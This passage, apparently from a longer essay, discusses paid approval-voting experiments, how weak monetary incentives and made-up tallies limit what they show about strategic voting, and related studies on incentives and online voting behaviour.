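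Experimenters already use starting balances of this kind. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), an online experiment that charged some participants for voting, people began with enough credit to pay for a vote in all 25 rounds. Those who paid one unit per vote started with 25 units, and those who paid three started with 75. (Participants voted as part of a game about contributing to a common pot, without approval ballots or several seats.)

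Zero may matter to people even if it doesn't affect the best response. Losing a cent may feel different from gaining one, and "tick everyone who pays" is an easy rule to follow. In the neutral-leader scenario with three seats, most people did tick exactly the candidates who paid something. If these are the reasons people cast the complete ballot, it is a rule of thumb like any other, and a voter who uses a different one isn't being less honest.

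Researchers could test this by adding 10 cents to every payment. A strategic voter wouldn't change their ballot, and neither would someone who ticks as many favourites as there are seats. Someone who ticks everyone who pays would now tick all five names. A voter who follows the threshold model would also tick more names if their threshold stayed the same, because that model multiplies a candidate's value by their attainability. For example, the voter with β = 2 and a threshold of 0.028, who ticks D and B when there is one seat, would tick everybody. The test would therefore also help to separate the explanations for the extra ticks.

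Weber's definition of sincerity avoids this problem because its cut-off is the voter's average, which rises and falls with the payments. In Scenarios A and B the average is 8.2 cents, so the only sincere ballot by that definition approves the two candidates worth 25 and 10 cents.

### When a mistake costs a cent

In Scenario B with one seat and no missing ballots, ticking only D was worth 13 cents and ticking both D and B was worth 12. A participant who ticked both missed the best ballot but still got 92% of the money, so it would be harsh to call that choice a failure of strategic voting.

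In a well-known set of experiments on auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid, participants' bids differed from the theoretical ones, and researchers took this as evidence against the theory. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that they should look at how much expected money participants lost by bidding differently, and that by this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the theory.

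A bid can be clearly wrong and still barely reduce the bidder's expected profit. Suppose an item is worth $8 to a bidder whose only rival is equally likely to bid any amount up to $10. The best bid is $4, with an expected profit of $1.60. A bid of $4.40 is 10% too high but lowers the expected profit by less than two cents.

Harrison later applied the same argument to experiments that seemed to refute expected utility theory, the standard account of how people should choose between gambles, and found most of that evidence uninformative or unconvincing. Critics answered that researchers still need the bids to judge how strongly the payments motivated people.

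If people don't care about a few cents, they should make every kind of mistake that is equally cheap. With one seat in Scenario B, the cheap mistakes all involve ticking too many names, because the only shorter ballot is a blank one, which elects C and pays a cent. Careless voting would therefore produce extra names, so they don't need a special explanation.

With three seats, however, the best response had two names, and ticking one name too few cost about as much as ticking one too many. When no ballots were missing, these were the expected earnings:

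| Ballot, three seats | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 30.3¢ | 31¢ |
| Two favourites | **35¢** | **36¢** |
| Three favourites | 30¢ | 30.75¢ |

Two names were the best response in these scenarios, so careless voters should have chosen one name or three about equally often. But 61.7% of the three-seat ballots had three names, and at most about 15% had one. These shares also include elections with missing ballots, where two names were again best. Weak incentives can explain why people missed the best response, but not why so many chose three names.

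Larger payments might not have helped either. In *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of payment for doing well, including no payment. Most often, the payments didn't change average performance. Introducing a small payment made a difference more often than increasing an existing one. The sample of studies wasn't random, and Camerer and Hogarth invite readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures.

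Payments helped most where extra effort reliably improves results. In one study, people took a memory test on accountants' checks. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct item, with bonuses for the top scorers, recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. They hardly did better at recognising items on a list (16.3 against 15.8). Payment lowered accuracy in another study, where people had to predict which students would win honours and had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while paid participants tended to use their own judgment instead and got 63%.

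According to Camerer and Hogarth, payments tend to have no effect when a task is too hard or when extra effort earns little more. Scenarios A and B have both features. To earn the last few cents, a voter had to compare lotteries among three or four candidates, and most people don't know a method for doing that. Practice and feedback might have more effect than larger payments.

Payment wasn't enough to make people vote well. In elections where their vote could matter, unpaid students cast a best response on 26% of two-seat ballots and 29% of three-seat ballots. The rates for paid participants were 20% in Scenario A and 14% in Scenario B. This doesn't show that payment made people vote worse, because the paid participants had a harder task, in which they had to allow for lotteries and missing ballots.

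### Strategic voting with almost nothing at stake

People sometimes vote strategically even when they have almost no financial reason to. In *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, Tal, Meir and Gal (2015) asked 134 people on Mechanical Turk to vote in a total of 2,379 elections. Each election had three candidates and one seat, and each participant cast one vote. Participants earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing otherwise. Before voting, they saw a poll of 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters. A computer then drew the other votes at random in proportion to the poll.

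Even with 103 voters, one vote rarely mattered. In one example, the candidates had 46, 31 and 26 votes in the poll, and the top two had a 0.9% chance of tying. Choosing the right candidate was therefore worth at most about a tenth of a cent, and practically nothing with 1,009 voters or more.

Yet when a participant's favourite was last in a poll of 1,009, most people switched to their second choice, doing so in 73% of cases if it was leading and 64% if it was the runner-up. Tal and colleagues excluded two groups from these figures: people who always voted for their favourite, and a small group who seemed to click at random and often chose the candidate who paid them nothing.

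So people sometimes vote strategically even when the stakes are tiny. The participants seem to have followed a simple rule, "don't waste your vote", which takes little effort. The order of the candidates in the poll had much more effect than the gaps between them. If voters in approval elections also react to who is ahead without working out what their vote is worth, the same rule may make them look strategic in some elections and careless in others.

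Some participants also switched to the poll leader when this lowered their expected earnings, as in the elections that Fairstein and colleagues studied. When their favourite was second in the poll, only 70% voted for it, compared with 92% when it was first. A later paper, *Strategic voting in the lab*, calls this "leader bias". Tal and colleagues suggest that voting for the leader may be another effortless default. They could rule out another common explanation, that voters see a candidate's lead as a sign of quality, only because the payments fixed each candidate's value.

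### What payments for each winner leave out

The paid experiment with several seats gave participants a fixed sum for each winner, so they had no financial reason to care about balance on the committee. This limits what the experiment can show about how the number of seats affects voting, because balance can be a concern only when there is more than one seat.

Suppose a voter wants at least one engineer and one lawyer on a board. They may tick only their favorite engineer when there is one seat to fill, but with three seats they have a reason to tick a lawyer too, even one they wouldn't have considered for the single seat. The experiment rules out this reason for longer ballots, so it may understate how much extra seats change ballots in real elections. Wanting balance could also shorten ballots, if the voter stops ticking engineers once one seems sure to win a seat.

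Experimenters could pay participants based on the whole committee instead of paying for each winner separately. With five candidates there are only ten possible committees of two and ten of three, so they could show participants a list with a payment for each committee. They could also place candidates and participants on a line, as Van der Straeten and colleagues did, and pay participants according to how close the nearest winner is to their own position. A second winner at the same position would then add nothing to the payment. Researchers could still calculate a best response under either scheme, but the task would be more complicated, and people fall back on rules of thumb in complicated tasks.

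Loyalty and self-expression are harder to reproduce in a paid experiment. Some people tick a hopeless candidate to show support, or refuse to tick a rival party's candidate even when doing so would be useful. Few people feel this way about an experimental candidate that is only a letter paying 10 cents. Tal and colleagues see an advantage in excluding a sense of duty, coalitions and links between candidates from their games, since voters then respond only to their preferences and the information they have. This makes sense for testing whether people can vote strategically, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how often they do so in a city election, where expressing support may be the main reason for voting.

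Participants also have goals they aren't paid to pursue. Camerer and Hogarth mention wanting to look intelligent by deciding quickly and wanting to do what the experimenter seems to expect. The second goal could affect the evidence that voters use the number of seats as a guide to how many candidates to approve. A participant who reads "three candidates will win" in the instructions may take it as a hint to approve three. Real ballots carry the same number, but voters who have followed the campaign have other information to use. The number of seats may therefore influence votes more in an experiment than in a town where people know the candidates.

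### Votes that no rival cast

In the paid experiment with several seats, participants voted in response to a tally the researchers had made up, and the researchers supplied the missing ballots, so everyone faced the same situation. But a voter's best response depends on how they expect others to vote, and the researchers did not measure those expectations.

The published best responses depend on the assumption that missing voters toss a coin for each candidate, and so tick 2.5 names on average. In Scenario B with two seats and one missing ballot, that assumption makes D and B the best ballot by a tenth of a cent. If the participant instead expects the missing voter to tick each candidate with a probability of 40%, or two names on average, the best ballot is D alone, which is worth 22.37 cents, compared with 22.26 for D and B. A participant who ticked only D because of this reasonable expectation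 would count as mistaken in the published analysis. Telling participants how the missing ballots come about, or asking them what they expect, would remove the ambiguity.

A made-up tally also can't change in response to a participant's vote. In the one-vote elections of Van der Straeten and colleagues, the other voters were real people with money at stake, and over four elections the votes became concentrated on two candidates. In a second game that Tal and colleagues ran, groups of three, five or seven people could see each other's current votes and took turns to change their own. Participants earned up to 20 cents per game. The researchers analysed choices in the groups of five, leaving out people who clicked at random or never left their favourite. When a different vote would have paid more at that moment, the remaining participants switched to it about 60% of the time. When their current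 vote was already the best, they kept it more than 90% of the time. In most games (84% with three people, 89% with five and 75% with seven), the votes stopped changing, nearly always at a point where no single voter could gain by switching.

Participants in the experiment with several seats were given a tally, so they could not learn from it how other people respond to the number of seats. If everyone ticks more names when three seats are open, the gaps between candidates' scores change, which may change the best ballot. Researchers can therefore measure how a voter first reacts to an extra seat, but not how a whole electorate would eventually vote.

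Members of a real group see the same results and react to each other, so their ballots aren't independent. Van der Straeten and colleagues had 126 people vote by approval, but in only six groups, and one unusual first election could influence everything a group did afterwards. An experiment that used real groups to compare two seats with three would need to randomly assign dozens of whole groups to match the precision that Scheuerman and colleagues got from about a hundred people voting alone.
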